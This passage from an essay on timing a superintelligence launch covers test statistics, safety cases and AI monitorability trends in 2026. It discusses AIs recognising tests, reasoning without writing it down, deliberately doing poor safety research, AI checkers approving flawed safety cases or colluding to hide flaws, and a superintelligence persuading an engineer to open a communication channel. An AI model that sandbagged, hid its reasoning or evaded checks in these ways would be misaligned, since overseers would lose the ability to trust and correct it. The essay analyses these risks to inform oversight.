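Even so, these tests distinguish poorly between moderately dangerous systems. A system with a 10% risk passes a test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. Each pass therefore favours the lower risk by a factor of only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. If both risks seemed equally likely at first, it would take 20 passes in a row to reach odds of ten to one in favour of the lower risk. The safer system has only a 12% chance of passing 20 in a row. Telling a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk with the same confidence would take about 255 straight passes.

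Tests are much better at exposing terrible systems. In Bostrom's model, people begin by thinking that the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. If the system doesn't change between tests, their average estimate falls like this:

| Tests passed in a row | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 20 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 1.1% |

The first pass rules out most of the worst cases. Each later pass adds less, and no number of passes can bring the estimated risk below 1%, because that was the lowest risk people considered at the start. To become more confident, they need some other reason to think a lower risk is possible.

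Bostrom assumes that good tests come out of safety research, so people can't run a new one whenever they like. One becomes available each time research has cut the risk by another 20%. At his rates of progress, that means about four tests in the first six years and then one roughly every 11 years. If people think their system is equally likely to have started at a 10% or a 20% risk, passing the first four tests would raise the odds in favour of the lower figure to only about 1.3 to one.

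He concludes that people should choose a rule for launching instead of a date. They should launch sooner if the system keeps passing tests and continue working on it if it fails. He points out that this is useful only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their plans.

### What AIs were like in late 2026

The most advanced AIs of 2026 violate some of the assumptions behind these calculations. Developers can often catch an AI misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. The UK's AI Security Institute, which studies how well this works in its pre-release tests of AIs, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some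 are weakening faster than they had expected.

One reason is that AIs need to write down less of their thinking. Jack Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's researchers are therefore working on ways to inspect the network's internal activity directly. If these methods work, they could reveal more than written reasoning does, since an AI can write down reasons that aren't its real ones.

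AIs also notice when people are testing them. In its written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor did, according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that this made its test results less useful. Testers can't tell whether an AI that recognised a test would have behaved as well if it hadn't.

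An AI that recognises tests and can think without writing its thoughts down could also deliberately do poor safety research without anyone noticing. Ethical doubts about a task might be enough to make it do so, even if it didn't want power. Anyone who hopes that AIs will solve alignment during a halt has to be able to tell when they aren't trying.

Lindsey also writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, because it may change an AI's behaviour only in situations that resemble the training. This is a problem for the 3/*n* rule, which works only if the tests resemble the situations the AI will face later. A superintelligence that nobody can stop will face situations unlike any that came before.

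In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure in other models, such as privacy violations, and improved the scores for all ten without making the models less capable. This suggests that AIs could make alignment research much faster. But the scores cover only failures that somebody has thought of measuring, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

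AIs' safety can improve at a different rate from people's ability to measure it. The timing models treat the risk at launch as a known number that falls each year. If the true risk falls while AIs become harder to check, people may have to wait long after the launch is safe enough, because they can't tell that it is.

### Proofs and safety cases

A mathematical proof of alignment could still be wrong even if a computer had checked every step, though it may seem to offer a certainty that tests can't. Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors in a risk assessment into three kinds: the general theory may be wrong, the model may describe the particular case badly, or the calculation may contain a mistake. If researchers are 99% sure of each part, they can be about 97% sure of the whole argument. A computer-checked proof makes the calculation almost certain, but this raises their overall confidence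 only to about 98%.

For a superintelligence, the theory would have to explain what it means for an AI to be aligned, and the model would have to describe the AI, its hardware and the world it acts in. Somebody would need to express ideas such as harm and consent in mathematics before a computer could prove anything about them. Yudkowsky therefore thought a pure theorem-prover wouldn't be pivotal, because nobody knew which theorem it should prove.

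It is easier to imagine a more modest proof, such as one showing that a program can communicate only through one channel if its hardware works as designed. But hardware can have flaws that a proof about the software alone would not reveal, such as the arithmetic error that affected between three and five million of Intel's Pentium processors in 1993. A superintelligence might also get around the channel in ways the proof did not account for, such as persuading an engineer to open another one.

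Engineers in industries such as nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. A safety case for a launch could combine proofs, tests and inspections of the AI's network. The main advantage of a safety case is that critics can identify exactly which step they doubt.

Safety cases can become long, however, and a chain of steps is less reliable than any one of them. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in one paper that put the risk from the New York collider below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, far larger than the paper's estimate of the risk. If a safety case for a superintelligence had 30 steps and researchers were 99% sure of each, they could be only 74% sure of all of them. Several short arguments,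 each enough on its own, would be better.

Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another attacks the assessment. They suggest testing a theory of rare disasters by checking its predictions about smaller, more common ones. This last suggestion fits AI well. Nobody should trust a theory's predictions about a superintelligence if it can't predict how often a weaker AI will lie or break rules. Correct predictions for ten generations of AIs would justify much more trust, though none of those AIs will have had a real chance to take over.

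### Could a superintelligence check what people can't?

Carlsmith particularly wants safe superintelligent help with the next steps in AI development, including making later systems safe. An AI checker would be most reliable when it reported a mistake, because people could check the mistake themselves, even if it was on page 4,000 of a safety case. If it reported no mistakes, they would have to trust that it had looked properly and was telling the truth.

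Suppose there is a 10% chance that a safety case contains a fatal flaw. A checker that tries will find such a flaw 90% of the time, but there is a 20% chance that it isn't really trying and will approve anything. The chance of a hidden flaw after a favourable report depends on who does the checking:

| Who approves the safety case | Remaining chance of a fatal flaw |
|---|---|
| One checker | 3.0% |
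| Ten copies of the same checker | 2.2% |
| Two unrelated checkers | 0.9% |

Ten copies of the same AI checking a safety case are likely to share the same motives, so if one isn't trying to find mistakes, the others probably aren't either. Two AIs with different developers and training methods are a better check, if they don't share a flaw or cooperate to hide one. People could also plant known mistakes in safety cases to see whether the checkers report them, but a checker that recognised the planted mistakes could report only those.

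Answers to moral questions are harder to check than engineering work. People can sometimes recognise a bad alignment target once somebody explains what is wrong with it, as with the parliament whose rules Cederborg criticised. But if a superintelligence defends a target with an argument no human can follow, people have no independent way to confirm that the target is good.

How people halt AI development affects how many independent checkers they have. An AI that shuts down every other project may leave itself as the only advanced AI in the world, and its makers would then be asking it to approve its own release or that of a successor it had designed. A treaty that stops new training but lets countries keep their existing AIs would leave several unrelated checkers, though they would be weaker. Getting stronger ones would require letting more than one project continue during the halt, which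 would make the halt harder to enforce.
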